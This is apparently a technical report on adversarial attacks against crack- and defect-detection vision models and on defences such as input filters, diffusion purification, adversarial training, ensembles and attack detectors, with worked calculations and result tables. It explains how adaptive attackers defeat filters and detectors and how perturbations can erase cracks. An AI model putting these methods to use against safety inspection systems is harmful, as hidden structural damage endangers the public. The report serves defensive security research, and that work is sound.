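| DeepFool | below 30% | 98% with feature squeezing, JPEG or smoothing; total-variation minimisation failed |
| FGSM | below 30% | all failed |
| PGD | below 30% | all failed |
| NewtonFool | 84% | no figures in the text |

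The researchers also tried adversarial training, which means training the model on attacked images, but their account of the results seems to contradict itself. They write that "all the defenses failed" against FGSM and PGD, and shortly afterwards that adversarial training seems robust. Most likely, "defenses" in the first statement means only the four filters. The soother study refers to a more detailed paper, *Towards Robustifying Image Classifiers against the Perils of Adversarial Attacks* (Anastasiou, Karagiorgou and colleagues, 2022), which uses "defense algorithms" for exactly those four and treats adversarial training separately. That paper also concludes that adversarial training worked best overall. The soother study shows its results for adversarial training in a bar chart and states no accuracy in the text, so it is hard to tell exactly how robust the model was.

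The filters' failure against PGD may also not show how well they work against subtle attacks. Anastasiou and colleagues list the settings for their tests on other Philips products (shaver parts and printed logos). If the soother test used the same ones, PGD had a budget of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 76 brightness steps, nearly ten times the common budget of 8/255. That could erase a crack 150 steps darker than its surroundings, and no filter can restore a crack that is no longer in the image. In *Machine Beats Machine*, Rožanec, Papamartzivanos and colleagues (2022) found that the difference between PGD-attacked and clean shaver images from the same factory was evident to the human eye. The listed budget for FGSM is even larger, 1.0, which would allow any pixel to take any value. But Anastasiou and colleagues describe the visible effect of FGSM as slight, so that figure may refer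 to a different scale.

The 98% result against DeepFool is less impressive than it looks. In the listed settings, feature squeezing kept 8 bits per value, the same as an ordinary image file, so it changed each value by at most half a brightness step. If that was enough to restore the right answer, saving the attacked image as an ordinary file would probably have done so too. DeepFool stops as soon as the model's answer changes, which leaves the image barely across the decision boundary, where almost any disturbance can push it back. An attacker who wanted the wrong answer to survive would push the image further past the boundary.

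Total-variation minimisation failed on the soothers even against DeepFool, perhaps because it damaged the images too badly for the classifier to recognise them. It did slightly better than the other filters on shaver parts sorted into three classes, one of them for faint flow lines. Anastasiou and colleagues conclude that each product and each attack may need a different defence. That is hard to arrange, because an owner can choose a filter to suit the product but doesn't know which attack is coming.

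All the figures for the soothers are accuracies, so they don't show how many defective parts the classifier passed. Anastasiou and colleagues made their attacked images using the undefended model, so their attacker didn't take the filters into account. The same is true of the attacker in the soother test if it followed the same procedure.

### When the attacker allows for the filter

*On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* measured how much that matters. The experiment used everyday photographs and DeepLab v2, a segmentation network that processes each image at three sizes. The attack applied FGSM repeatedly to push the prediction for every pixel towards the label to which the network gave the lowest probability, changing each pixel's brightness by at most 8 steps.

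The researchers put one of four random filters in front of the network: JPEG compression at a quality between 50 and 100, blurring, random shifts in colour, or conversion to greyscale with random weights for red, green and blue. On unattacked images, none of the filters changed the IoU by more than about 2%. An attacker who knew which filter was in use averaged the gradient over ten random versions of it and, for JPEG, ignored the rounding when computing the gradient. Both techniques come from Athalye and colleagues.

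| Filter | IoU when the attack ignores the filter | IoU when the attack allows for it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | – |
| JPEG | 47.7% | 19.7% |
| Blur | 43.5% | 18.4% |
| Colour shifts | 33.5% | 15.7% |
| Greyscale | 25.2% | 13.6% |

JPEG compression raised the IoU by 32 points when the attacker didn't know about the filter, but by only 4 when the attacker did. In the second case, greyscale conversion did slightly worse than no filter.

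Keeping the choice of filter secret wouldn't have helped much. An attack designed for colour shifts reduced the IoU behind the JPEG filter to 17.2%, lower than the attack designed for JPEG did. With no filter, it reduced the IoU to 12.0%. Some wrong guesses did weaken the attack, as one designed for JPEG left the IoU at 50.0% behind the greyscale filter. But an attacker who doesn't know which filter is in use can prepare for several at once.

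The same study examined a step that cleans the finished mask instead of the image, by encouraging neighbouring pixels to take the same label. The step made a network appear more robust to ordinary FGSM, but only because it raised the network's average confidence from 95.2% to 99.1%, which shrank the gradient. A targeted attack did as much damage with the step as without it. For cracks, such a step also risks giving a thin line the label of the concrete on both sides.

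*Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) reached a similar result for feature squeezing. Its attack kept only those altered images that still fooled the model after the filter reduced their colour depth. On small colour photographs reduced to 3 bits, the attack needed larger changes than it did without the filter, but they were still too small to see.

### Filters that distort measurements

*Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested filters on two tasks: finding stop signs and estimating the distance to the vehicle ahead. The "randomisation" filter can resize the image, add a border or add noise. The table shows the results under FGSM. A negative distance error means the estimate was off in the opposite direction to the attack.

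| Filter | mAP for stop signs | Distance error at 0–20 m | Distance error at 60–80 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.7% | 18.3 m | 4.7 m |
| Median | 85.5% | 17.6 m | 1.0 m |
| Randomisation | 75.6% | 4.6 m | −22.0 m |
| Reduced colour depth | 74.0% | 19.5 m | −0.9 m |

The median filter helped the detector find stop signs, which are large and have thick outlines. It wouldn't help a detector find a crack two pixels wide.

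Randomisation cut the error for close vehicles by about three quarters but created a large new error for distant ones. The filter itself seems to have caused the new error, because on images with harmless random noise, the error at 60–80 m was 0.14 m without a filter and −24.2 m with randomisation.

A crack-measuring system could have the same problem, because resizing an image changes the number of pixels a crack covers. If a random filter enlarged the image by 10% and the software didn't correct for it, the 1.61 mm crack in Rostami and colleagues' measurements would be recorded as 1.77 mm. Its rating would change from "Medium" to "Critical" even though nobody had attacked the system.

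In the stop-sign tests without a filter, mAP was 95.1% under the many-step attack APGD but only 72.7% under the single-step attack FGSM. When a many-step attack does less damage than a single-step one, it is a warning sign that the attack is faulty. Chen and colleagues suggest that APGD had little effect because there was only one kind of object to find. Crack detection usually has only one kind too, so a tester should check that APGD is working properly before trusting a high score against it.

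### Purification with a generative model

Purification replaces the fixed filter with a model that has learned what ordinary images look like. Most recent versions use a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. Training teaches it to turn noise into a realistic picture in small steps. To purify a photograph x, the software first adds noise to it:

noisy image = √a · x + √(1 − a) · noise

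The defence then runs the diffusion model to remove the noise. The added noise masks the attacker's pattern, which the model replaces with plausible texture. Lowering a adds more noise. At a = 0.9, with pixel values scaled from −1 to 1, the noise is typically about 40 brightness steps.

The amount of noise is a compromise between removing the attacker's perturbation and preserving the image. *Divide and Conquer* (2025) shows this for DiffPure, an earlier purification method. With the noise setting at 0.2, part of the perturbation survived. At 0.4, the perturbation was gone, but the content of the image had begun to change and the result no longer moved towards the original class.

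The compromise looks worse for cracks. The formula shrinks everything in the photograph by the same factor, √a. If the attacker changes pixels by 8 brightness steps and a faint crack is 16 steps darker than the concrete, the crack is only twice as strong as the attack at every noise level. The crack's pixels form a line, and that shape is all the diffusion model can use to distinguish the crack from the attack.

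*Divide and Conquer* proposes adding more noise to the regions that matter most to the classifier and less to the rest. On everyday photographs, this preserved the content better than the other methods compared. But to a good crack classifier, the crack itself matters most, so this method would add the most noise where an inspector most needs a clear image.

Nguyen and Ta (2026), by contrast, argue in *NADD* that existing methods use too little noise. They add more at every stage, including while the model reconstructs the image. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, their method classified 44.23% of images correctly under AutoAttack, about two percentage points more than the previous record. This is real progress on a task with 1,000 classes, but the model still misclassifies more than half of the attacked images. If defences do need more noise, the problem with faint cracks also becomes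 harder to solve.

### Could it erase a crack or draw one?

There seems to be no published test of purification on crack images. In principle, a generative model used for purification could erase real cracks or add false ones, because it fills in whatever its training data makes likely. Bischof and colleagues deliberately trained a different kind of generator to add and remove surface damage, and applied it to photographs of concrete.

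A simple calculation shows how this could happen by accident. Suppose a model has learned from the bridge decks in SDNET2018, where 14.9% of tiles are cracked. After the software adds noise to a tile with a faint crack, the remaining traces are three times as likely to come from a cracked tile as from a sound one. The odds of a crack are then

(0.149 / 0.851) × 3 ≈ 0.52

which is a probability of about 34%. A model that reproduces these odds faithfully will paint sound concrete over the real crack about two times in three. If half of the training tiles had been cracked, it would keep the crack three times in four. But then it would also draw more false cracks, because a stain or scratch on a sound tile can leave the same traces. Changing the mixture of training images exchanges one error for the other.

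Huang, Alsinglawi and Al-qudah (2025), in *DBLP*, try to preserve content by giving the purifying model edge maps of the image at several scales. This might suit cracks better than plain purification, since a clear crack produces two long edges, though a hairline crack may produce none strong enough to register. If the software computes the edge maps from the attacked photograph, an attacker can also try to weaken real edges or add false ones.

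Speed is becoming less of an obstacle. Nguyen and Ta call existing diffusion methods "impractically slow", but Huang and colleagues report about 0.2 seconds per image. At that rate, purifying all 56,092 tiles of SDNET2018 would take about three hours. *Report on adversarial, context-aware and anomaly detection techniques* (Pikoulis, Mavrokefalidis and Lalos, 2026) describes early versions of two purifiers from the EU project GuardAI, one of them a lightweight model for segmentation. The project targets vehicles and drones with limited computing power, and drones also inspect bridges.

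Published robustness figures for purification deserve as much suspicion as those for other random defences. A diffusion model takes many steps and uses fresh noise each time, which can mask the gradient. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites a thorough re-evaluation that found earlier work had overestimated the benefit. Nguyen and Ta say that their gains don't rely on masked gradients, but a test by someone trying to break the method would be stronger evidence.

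Purification can replace a crack in the photograph with realistic, undamaged concrete. Unlike blurring, this change isn't visible to an inspector who sees only the processed image, so the software should keep the original photograph and show it alongside.

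## Training on attacked images

Adversarial training means training a model on attacked images with their correct labels. It changes the model itself, unlike an input filter, so the owner needs the training data and has to retrain. Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, call it the most successful approach for image classifiers, and it seems to have worked better than the filters in the factory tests on baby soothers. There is little evidence from crack images, and the most detailed results on cracked structures come from vibration sensors instead of cameras.

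### One training step

Ordinary training looks for the parameters θ that make the average loss L small. Adversarial training looks for parameters that keep the loss small even after the worst change an attacker can make within the budget:

min_θ E_{x,y} [ max_δ L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

E is the average over the training images x and their labels y. The attacker seeks the inner maximum, and the trainer seeks the outer minimum. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large neural network, so the software approximates it with an attack, usually PGD.

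In one training step, the software runs PGD on each tile in a batch of, say, 64, while keeping the model's parameters fixed. It then computes the loss on the altered tiles, using the original labels, and adjusts the parameters to reduce that loss. The adjusted model has different weaknesses, so the software discards the altered tiles and runs PGD again on the next batch.

In the linear classifier from the section on pixel changes, a change of 2/255 per pixel lowered a cracked tile's score from +1.0 to −0.18, which raises its loss from 0.31 to 0.79. The drop of 1.18 was ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. Training on attacked images can reduce the drop by shrinking the weights on pixels that carry little information about cracks. If training halves that sum and the clean tile still scores +1.0, the same attack lowers the score only to +0.41, and the classifier still reports the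 crack.

### What it costs

Training on attacked images takes much longer than ordinary training. PGD with seven steps needs seven gradient calculations before the one that updates the parameters, so each training step takes about eight times as long. Yang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing robustness of data-driven SHM models*, describe a faster version that uses a single FGSM step from a random starting point. Segmentation models take even longer to train this way, because an effective attack on them needs many steps. *SegPGD* (2022) proposed a faster attack partly for this reason.

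Training on attacked images may also make the model less accurate on unattacked ones. Suppose one tile has a crack 16 brightness steps darker than the concrete, and an otherwise identical tile has no crack. With a budget of 8/255, an attacker can lighten the crack by 8 steps in the first image and darken a matching line by 8 in the second. The two images are then identical but have opposite labels, so no model can classify both correctly. Training on such pairs may teach the model to ignore faint lines even in unattacked images.

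The training budget should therefore stay below half the contrast of the faintest crack the detector has to find. With a budget of 2/255, a 16-step crack keeps at least 12 steps of contrast. But a smaller budget protects only against smaller attacks.

### Two crack studies that promise robustness

The generator of Bischof and colleagues, which makes damaged surfaces look undamaged and the reverse, produces what they call counterfactual images. Training a classifier on these is a relative of adversarial training. The classifier's loss adds up three averages:

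loss = −log p(undamaged) on undamaged photographs − log p(damaged) on damaged photographs − log p(fake) on generated images

Adversarial training keeps the label "cracked" on an attacked photograph of a crack, whereas this method changes it to "fake". The change makes sense when the generator has erased the crack, because "cracked" would then be wrong. But it means the classifier is not trained directly to recognise a crack that an attacker has only weakened.

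Bischof and colleagues attacked images of apples with ten steps of PGD at increasing strength. They show the improvement over an ordinary classifier in a chart but don't state the scores. The generator's own classification output was about as vulnerable as an ordinary model. Under strong enough perturbations, the models classified every apple as undamaged, and a crack detector that failed in the same way would miss every crack.

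Bischof and colleagues' training barely changed their best model's accuracy on clean images, which went from 98.0% to 97.9%. That model combines a convolutional network and a transformer. Plain ResNets, which are common in crack detection, missed far more damaged apples in clean images after the training. The miss rate rose from 5.4% to 23.7% with ResNet18 and from 5.6% to 17.4% with ResNet50. The paper's claim that the training causes no significant drop in accuracy on clean images therefore doesn't hold for the ResNets.

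On concrete, where the counterfactuals served only to locate cracks, the IoU was 12% lower than that of the best models trained on hand-drawn masks. This is impressive for a method that needs only a label for each image.

*Robust Lightweight Crack Classification for Real-Time UAV Bridge Inspection* uses "robust" to mean resistant to poor imaging conditions. During training, the software randomly adds seven kinds of degradation to the images, including motion blur, fog, shadows and low light. It doesn't search for the changes most likely to fool the classifier. The paper reports no attack on the trained classifier.

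The test set contained 2,043 bridge-deck tiles from SDNET2018, 304 of them cracked. The table gives error counts calculated from the published rates. Focal loss gives more weight in training to tiles that the model classifies poorly, and the attention module gives more weight to the parts of the image that matter most for the decision.

| Training | Cracked tiles missed (of 304) | False alarms (of 1,739) |
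|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 109 | 39 |
| With simulated degradation | 77 | 85 |
| With simulated degradation and focal loss | 87 | 54 |
| The same, plus an attention module | 97 | 41 |

Simulated degradation alone prevented 32 misses but more than doubled the false alarms. The researchers chose the last version for use on drones because it raises few false alarms and so saves inspectors' time. That version still misses 32% of the cracked tiles when the images are not attacked.

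Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya (2026) use a similar label for steel inspection in *RobustDefect-LLM*. They call their system "robustness-aware" but say this doesn't guarantee robustness. Their classifier sorts steel defects into six kinds, including crazing, a network of fine cracks. Its accuracy fell from 99.26% to 87.78% under mild image degradation and below 40% under stronger degradation. They didn't test it against adversarial attacks. Buyers of a "robust" crack detector need to know which attacks it was tested against, and at what ε.

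### Vibration data from cracked structures

Yang and colleagues trained and tested models against attacks, using sensor signals. They built a 1:20 scale model of a three-span bridge and loaded it until it cracked. Then they towed a small car across it and recorded the vibrations with 18 sensors. A neural network classified the bridge as having no damage, one crack, two cracks or two larger cracks. They also used recordings from the three-storey structure at Los Alamos, whose data Champneys and colleagues had attacked, this time with 17 states to tell apart.

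Their method adds a second term to the usual loss on attacked examples:

loss = classification error + β × log(1 + Σ exp(αₙsₙ − αₚsₚ))

The second term, circle loss, compares sₚ, the similarity between the features of two examples of the same state, with sₙ, the similarity between those of different states. With both weights α set to 1, the loss is 0.40 when sₚ = 0.9 and sₙ = 0.2, and 0.80 when sₚ = 0.6 and sₙ = 0.8. Training therefore groups examples of the same state and separates them from the others, which should leave fewer examples near a decision boundary. The weights α are larger for pairs further from their target, so training concentrates on those pairs.

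Yang and colleagues trained this model on a mixture of FGSM, PGD and C&W attacks. C&W searches for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer. The researchers tested the model with FGSM, C&W and two other attacks, BIM (a close relative of PGD) and AdvGAN (which trains a network to generate the changes). The table shows accuracy, with ε = 0.003 for the bridge and ε = 0.1 for the three-storey structure. These budgets apply to sensor signals, so they can't be compared with pixel budgets.

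| Data and attack | Ordinary training | Trained on FGSM | Trained on PGD | Trained on the mixture, with circle loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge, no attack | 99.5% | 98.9% | 94.8% | 97.0% |
| Bridge, FGSM | 38.1% | 84.1% | 86.9% | 87.0% |
| Bridge, BIM | 26.8% | 79.2% | 80.3% | 81.1% |
| Bridge, C&W | 1.2% | 9.8% | 25.2% | 25.2% |
| Bridge, AdvGAN | 71.3% | 65.6% | 91.5% | 93.9% |
| Three storeys, no attack | 99.6% | 97.6% | 98.5% | 95.9% |
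| Three storeys, FGSM | 13.8% | 66.8% | 70.8% | 77.2% |
| Three storeys, BIM | 6.5% | 63.0% | 69.5% | 76.5% |
| Three storeys, C&W | 0.0% | 16.9% | 25.2% | 55.5% |
| Three storeys, AdvGAN | 41.1% | 80.8% | 83.8% | 84.3% |

Adversarial training raised accuracy on the bridge under BIM from about 27% to 80%, but lowered accuracy on clean data by a few percentage points. Testing only with BIM would have badly overestimated the protection, because C&W reduced the same models to 25%. The model with circle loss had trained on C&W, but on the bridge it did no better against that attack than the model trained only on PGD.

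Circle loss itself seems to have added little on the bridge. Without it, the model Yang and colleagues trained on the mixture of attacks reached 78.3% under BIM, compared with 81.1% with it. On the three-storey structure, the advantage over PGD training was much larger, particularly under C&W. However, part of that gain may come from the mixture of attacks rather than circle loss, because the PGD-trained model was not trained on C&W.

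The training also made the models more tolerant of random noise. At the highest noise level tested on the bridge, accuracy was 86.0% with the new method and 69.5% with ordinary training. An owner with noisy sensors might want the new method even if attacks were not a concern.

All these figures are accuracies, so they don't show how often a model classified a cracked bridge as undamaged. Accuracy counts that error the same as mistaking two cracks for one. The clean accuracies for ordinary training are probably too high, because they cover the whole dataset, including the 70% that the models trained on.

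### Masks that protect large objects and lose small ones

Halmosi and colleagues tested 22 adversarially trained segmentation models on everyday photographs and street scenes. They ran ten attacks with an ε of 8/255 on every image and used the most damaging result. The table shows the results for one network, PSPNet, on street scenes. The IoU is averaged over the images, so each image counts equally.

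| Training | Pixel accuracy, clean | Pixel accuracy, attacked | IoU, clean | IoU, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.1% | 0.0% | 52.6% | 0.0% |
| Half of each batch attacked with SegPGD | 91.8% | 0.0% | 47.3% | 0.0% |
| All of each batch attacked with SegPGD | 83.3% | 69.8% | 32.4% | 22.7% |

The SegPGD training method uses half clean and half attacked images, and *SegPGD* reports significantly better robustness than earlier methods. Halmosi and colleagues found almost no robustness in models trained this way. The models had seemed both robust and accurate on clean images only because earlier tests used weaker attacks. Training only on attacked images gave some protection, but IoU on clean images fell by 20 points.

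Croce, Singh and Hein trained another group of models entirely on attacked images, starting from a backbone that was already robust. On clean images, these models performed similarly to ordinary ones. Under attack, one of them still labelled 55.5% of the object pixels correctly, but its IoU on objects, averaged over the images, fell from 43.5% to 7.5%.

Halmosi and colleagues attribute this difference to object size, saying that the models had learned to resist attacks on the largest objects but not on small ones. In their example images, the attacks removed small birds from the mask completely but left much of a large bird.

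IoU is usually computed after pooling the pixels of all images, which hides such losses. Suppose a model marks a wide crack of 6,000 pixels perfectly in one photograph and misses a hairline crack of 200 pixels in another. The pooled IoU is 6,000 / 6,200, or 97%, while the average of the two photographs' separate IoUs is 50%.

Adversarial training may therefore sacrifice accuracy on thin cracks, though this is an inference, since the study included no crack images. Background made up 74% of the pixels in its everyday photographs, and some of the models stayed accurate under attack mainly on that background. In OmniCrack30k, background makes up 98% of the pixels, so training can lower the average loss much more by classifying the background correctly than by finding the cracks. The resulting detector could return blank masks under attack and still have very high pixel accuracy.

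A crack has a small area but, unlike a small bird, may run across the whole image, so a model could still recognise parts of the crack in many places. How far this offsets the bias is unknown.

### The Erosion Attack

Training could give small objects more weight. EroSeg, the attack from *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness*, does this to some extent. Its rising confidence threshold starts at 0.8, so it first attacks correctly labelled pixels below that level, which tend to lie along edges or in small objects. After step t, the threshold is

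τₜ = 1 − 0.2 × e^(−0.8t)

This gives 0.91 after one step, 0.96 after two and 0.98 after three. Object pixels have a weight of 0.7 and background pixels 0.3.

For a crack, those weights are far too close together. In the earlier example of a 600-pixel crack in a 224 × 224 image, the crack pixels have a combined weight of 420 and the background pixels 14,873, so the crack's share rises from 1.2% to only 2.7%. Equal influence would require a crack weight of about 0.988. The confidence threshold may help by excluding many background pixels at first, but most of them return within a few steps.

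The training method EroSeg-AT minimises the combined loss on clean and attacked images. The table shows the DeepLabv3 network's IoU on everyday photographs, averaged over object classes.

| Training | No attack | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.2% | 8.6% | 5.5% |
| On PGD with 7 steps | 65.8% | 38.0% | 25.1% |
| On EroSeg with 7 steps | 71.5% | 39.9% | 26.6% |

EroSeg-AT improves on PGD training mainly on clean images, where its IoU is almost 6 points higher, compared with a gain of less than 2 points under attack. All three models also lost about a third of their remaining score when PGD took 20 steps instead of 10, so a longer attack would probably lower their scores further. Because EroSeg-AT trains on both clean and attacked images, it needs testing against the ten attacks that Halmosi and colleagues used on models trained on similar mixtures. The published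 test used only PGD and C&W.

The paper also doesn't show whether the method protects thin objects. Its tests included no cracks, and it reports only averages over all kinds of object. The street scenes contain poles, which are long and narrow, but the paper gives no separate figure for them.

### When the protection fails

A model trained on one attack can be more vulnerable to a different attack than an undefended model is. Under the AdvGAN attack on the bridge data, the FGSM-trained model scored 65.6% and the undefended model scored 71.3%. Training on several attacks makes this less likely but does not rule it out, as the C&W results show.

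Protection also declines as the attack's pixel changes get larger. Under BIM, the bridge model trained with circle loss scored 90.6% at an ε of 0.001, 81.1% at 0.003 and 57.2% at 0.005. On the three-storey structure, accuracy fell from 85.9% to 54.4% when ε rose from 0.05 to 0.15. Training with a larger ε would help against larger changes, but ε would soon exceed half the contrast of a faint crack.

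The model may also be vulnerable on new surfaces, because the attacked images it trains on are all made from its training set. A detector trained on smooth bridge decks may not resist the same attack on rough tunnel lining or a steel weld. The results above can't settle this, because Yang and colleagues trained and tested on the same structures, and the drone study divided SDNET2018 by tile, so similar pieces of concrete could appear in both the training and test sets. The drone researchers recommend dividing future data by structure. Attack tests should do the same and keep whole bridges out of training.

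The shortage of crack images makes training on attacked images harder. If 70% of the bridge-deck tiles are used for training, the training set contains about 1,400 cracked tiles, taken from at most 54 photographs. PGD can produce endless altered versions of those cracks, but it can't produce cracks with new shapes. Generated images could add variety. *Defect Image Sample Generation With Diffusion Prior for Steel Surface Defect Recognition* (2024) takes this approach for steel, where defects occur unpredictably and images of them are scarce. It warns that the image generator Stable Diffusion, if not adapted first, produces poor images that could make the classifier worse.

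Bischof and colleagues found that counterfactual training needs roughly equal numbers of damaged and undamaged images to remain stable. Discarding undamaged images to balance the bridge-deck portion of the SDNET2018 dataset would leave only 4,050 of its 13,620 images.

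## Combining models, detecting attacks and comparing sensors

An owner can also leave the crack detector as it is and add a check, such as more crack detectors, a program that looks for signs of tampering, or a second sensor. This helps only if an image that fools the crack detector doesn't also fool the check.

### Three ways to combine models

An ensemble is a group of models that perform the same task. Averaging takes the mean of the models' probabilities of "crack". A majority vote turns each probability into a yes or no and uses the more common result. An any-model alarm reports a crack if at least one model does.

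Suppose three models each miss 30% of attacked cracks. If their errors are independent, the ensemble's miss rates are

majority vote: 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 21.6%

any-model alarm: 0.3³ = 2.7%

If the models all miss the same cracks, both rules miss 30%, and the two extra models achieve nothing.

The any-model alarm causes more false alarms. If each model flags 5% of sound tiles, again independently, the ensemble flags 1 − 0.95³ = 14.3%. On the 11,595 uncracked bridge-deck tiles in SDNET2018, that is about 1,650 false alarms, compared with about 580 for a single model and 84 for a majority vote. The any-model alarm also makes it easier for an attacker to cause a false detection, because the attacker has to fool only one model. An attack that makes each model report a nonexistent crack 30% of the time would succeed 65.7% of the time against the any-model alarm and 21.6% against the majority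 vote.

Averaging gives too much influence to an overconfident model. If two models put the probability of a crack at 0.65 and an attacker lowers the third model's estimate to 0.02, the average is 0.44. At a threshold of 0.5, the ensemble reports no crack, although two of its three models detect one.

Crack researchers already use ensembles to improve accuracy. König and colleagues say ensembles work well for segmentation and often generalise better, since each model may have learned to focus on different features. Nobody seems to have published a test of an ensemble of crack detectors under attack.

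### Why the models fail together

Attacks make errors coincide because a perturbation made for one model often transfers to others that rely on similar features. Even partial overlap spoils the arithmetic above. Suppose 20% of attacked cracks carry a perturbation that fools all three models, and each model independently misses 12.5% of the rest. Each model still misses 30% overall, but the any-model alarm now misses

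0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125³ = 20.2%

instead of 2.7%.

In *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026) measured how much 11 models trained on driving scenes share their weaknesses. Six of the models draw boxes and five draw masks. The researchers ran 40 steps of PGD, with an ε of 16/255, on a Faster R-CNN detector with a ResNet-50 backbone, then gave the attacked images to the other ten models. The table shows the results.

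| Backbone of the other model | Share of mAP lost |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (three models) | 92% each |
| ResNet-101, a deeper version (four models) | 74% to 80% |
| Transformer (three models) | 47% to 57% |

The backbone mattered more than the task. Two of the three models in the first row draw masks, but they were affected as much as the one that draws boxes. Three crack detectors adapted from the same public model would probably behave like the models in that row, even if different suppliers sold them.

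Combining a convolutional network with a transformer should therefore make shared errors less common, though the transformers still lost about half their score. PGD also isn't designed to transfer between models, and newer attacks such as OSFD transfer better.

An attacker who knows about the ensemble can also target all its models at once by running PGD on the sum of their losses. The review *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) covers many attacks that use several substitute models this way. One of them, AdaEA, adjusts the weight of each substitute to reduce conflicts between their gradients. Another, Ghost Networks, needs only one real substitute and creates many variants of it by randomly disabling parts and altering connections.

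### Training models to have different weaknesses

Combining different models can make them harder to fool, as the linear classifier from the section on pixel changes illustrates. A change of 2/255 per pixel lowered its score by 1.18. If two such classifiers have weights of equal size whose signs agree at only half of the pixels, a change aimed at the first doesn't affect the second's score, because the increases and decreases cancel out. An attacker who wants to fool both can use only the pixels where the signs agree, which lowers each score by 0.59. A cracked tile that scored +1.0 on both falls to +0.41, so both still report the crack. Doubling the change to 4/255 per pixel hides the crack from both.

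Several training methods are meant to create this kind of difference. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) describes GAL, which reduces the number of independent directions in which an attack can succeed, and DVERGE, which uses a measure of diversity to reduce models' shared weaknesses. *Measuring the Contribution of Multiple Model Representations in Detecting Adversarial Instances* (2021) summarises a method by Bagnall, Bunescu and Stewart that trains models to agree on clean images and disagree on attacked ones, so that disagreement can serve as a warning.

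Making each model more robust can make an ensemble less diverse. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports experiments on the Lipschitz constant, which limits how much a change in the input can change a model's output. Lowering it made each model harder to fool, but it also made the models more alike, so attacks transferred more easily between them, which weakened the ensemble. An owner therefore can't judge an ensemble's robustness by testing its models separately.

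Researchers also disagree about how to train the models together. *Learning from Peers* (2025) criticises methods such as GAL for updating all the models through one shared optimiser, which causes conflicts between them. It criticises DVERGE because each model learns to fix its own weaknesses but not those of the ensemble. Its own method uses a loss for the whole ensemble but updates each model separately, and it reports the lowest success rate for attacks passed between models. Nobody seems to have tested these methods on crack-detection models.

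### Detecting attacked images

An attack detector checks images for tampering without changing the inspection model. Rožanec and colleagues tested this on 1,194 photographs of a decorative shaver part from the Philips factory, some of them attacked with PGD. They described each photograph in three ways: by features from a public ResNet-18 network, by the number of pixels at each brightness, and by its structural similarity to a plain white image.

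They then compared methods that learn from labelled examples with methods that group images without labels. K-means, which divides images into a chosen number of groups, separated attacked from clean images perfectly with all three descriptions. Logistic regression and CatBoost, which were both trained on the correct labels, scored below 0.03 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

That contrast is hard to believe. K-means with two groups divides the images with a flat boundary, which logistic regression can also learn, so if k-means separated them perfectly, logistic regression should have come close. A mistake in the experiment or in the reported scores is more likely than a real failure of logistic regression.

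The perfect score for k-means is also less useful than it looks, because k-means always finds two groups when set to find two, even if nobody has attacked anything. On bridge photographs it might separate wet concrete from dry. Rožanec and colleagues also tried DBSCAN, which doesn't need the number of groups set in advance. With the similarity score, it misplaced at most one image. But it needed at least ten similar images to start a group, so a handful of attacked photographs might not form one.

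The shaver images were an easy test for two other reasons. A production line photographs the same part repeatedly, so tampering stands out more than it would on concrete with stains and changing light, and the attack itself was visible. Rožanec and colleagues leave open whether the similarity score would detect a subtle attack.

They didn't test an attacker who knows about the detector. Such an attacker can add the detector's loss to the crack model's loss to find a change that fools both. *Adversarial Example Defenses* includes a defence built from three separate attack detectors, and an adaptive attacker fooled all three at once with changes that were still small.

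### When almost every flag is false

Even a good attack detector produces mostly false flags if attacks are rare. Suppose an owner checks 100,000 images, 10 of them attacked, with a detector that catches 95% of attacked images and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. It would flag about 1,000 clean images and only 9 or 10 attacked ones.

| | Images | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked | 10 | 9.5 |
| Clean | 99,990 | 999.9 |

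On average, 9.5 of about 1,009 flags are correct, or 0.94%. A reviewer will open more than a hundred flagged images for each attacked one. For half the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.0095%, or roughly one clean image in 10,500.

Counting flags over the whole collection doesn't help, because the number of false flags would typically vary by about 31 from one set of 100,000 images to the next, which is much more than the 9.5 real ones. Counting flags for each structure might help. If all ten attacked images show one bridge with 200 photographs, that bridge would get about 11 flags instead of the usual 2, which would rarely happen by chance. An attacker can avoid this by altering only one or two photographs, but any other photograph that shows the damage could then reveal it.

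### Comparing boxes with masks

Chen, Monteuuis and Petit's main proposal was to run two models on the same image, one that draws boxes and one that draws masks, and check whether they agree. A box and a mask match if they carry the same label and overlap enough, for example with an IoU above 50%. If a is the share of boxes with a matching mask and b is the share of masks with a matching box, the consistency score is

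C = 2ab / (a + b)

With ten boxes, eight masks and six matches, a is 0.6, b is 0.75 and C is 0.67. The system flags an image if C falls below a chosen threshold.

Researchers tested 30 pairs of models with attacks aimed at one model in each pair. They measured detection by the AUC, the chance that a random attacked image is rated more suspicious than a random clean one. The AUC was above 85% for every pair and 99.9% for the best. The best pairs had similar designs and the same type of backbone. An attack on one model transferred to the other, but the two models detected different nonexistent objects in different places, and this disagreement revealed the attack. The owner of such a pair learns that something is wrong but has no correct answer to use instead. An ensemble needs dissimilar models, because a pair with different backbones is more likely to leave one model working.

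The table shows results for one pair of models, including attacks on both at once. In the last row, the attacker also optimised for agreement between the two models' outputs.

| Attack | mAP, boxes | mAP, masks | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8% | 19.8% | 0.91 |
| On the box model | 0.04% | 7.1% | 0.10 |
| On the mask model | 18.2% | 0.01% | 0.06 |
| On both | 0.12% | 0.37% | 0.34 |
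| On both, with a reward for agreement | 1.2% | 2.7% | 0.52 |

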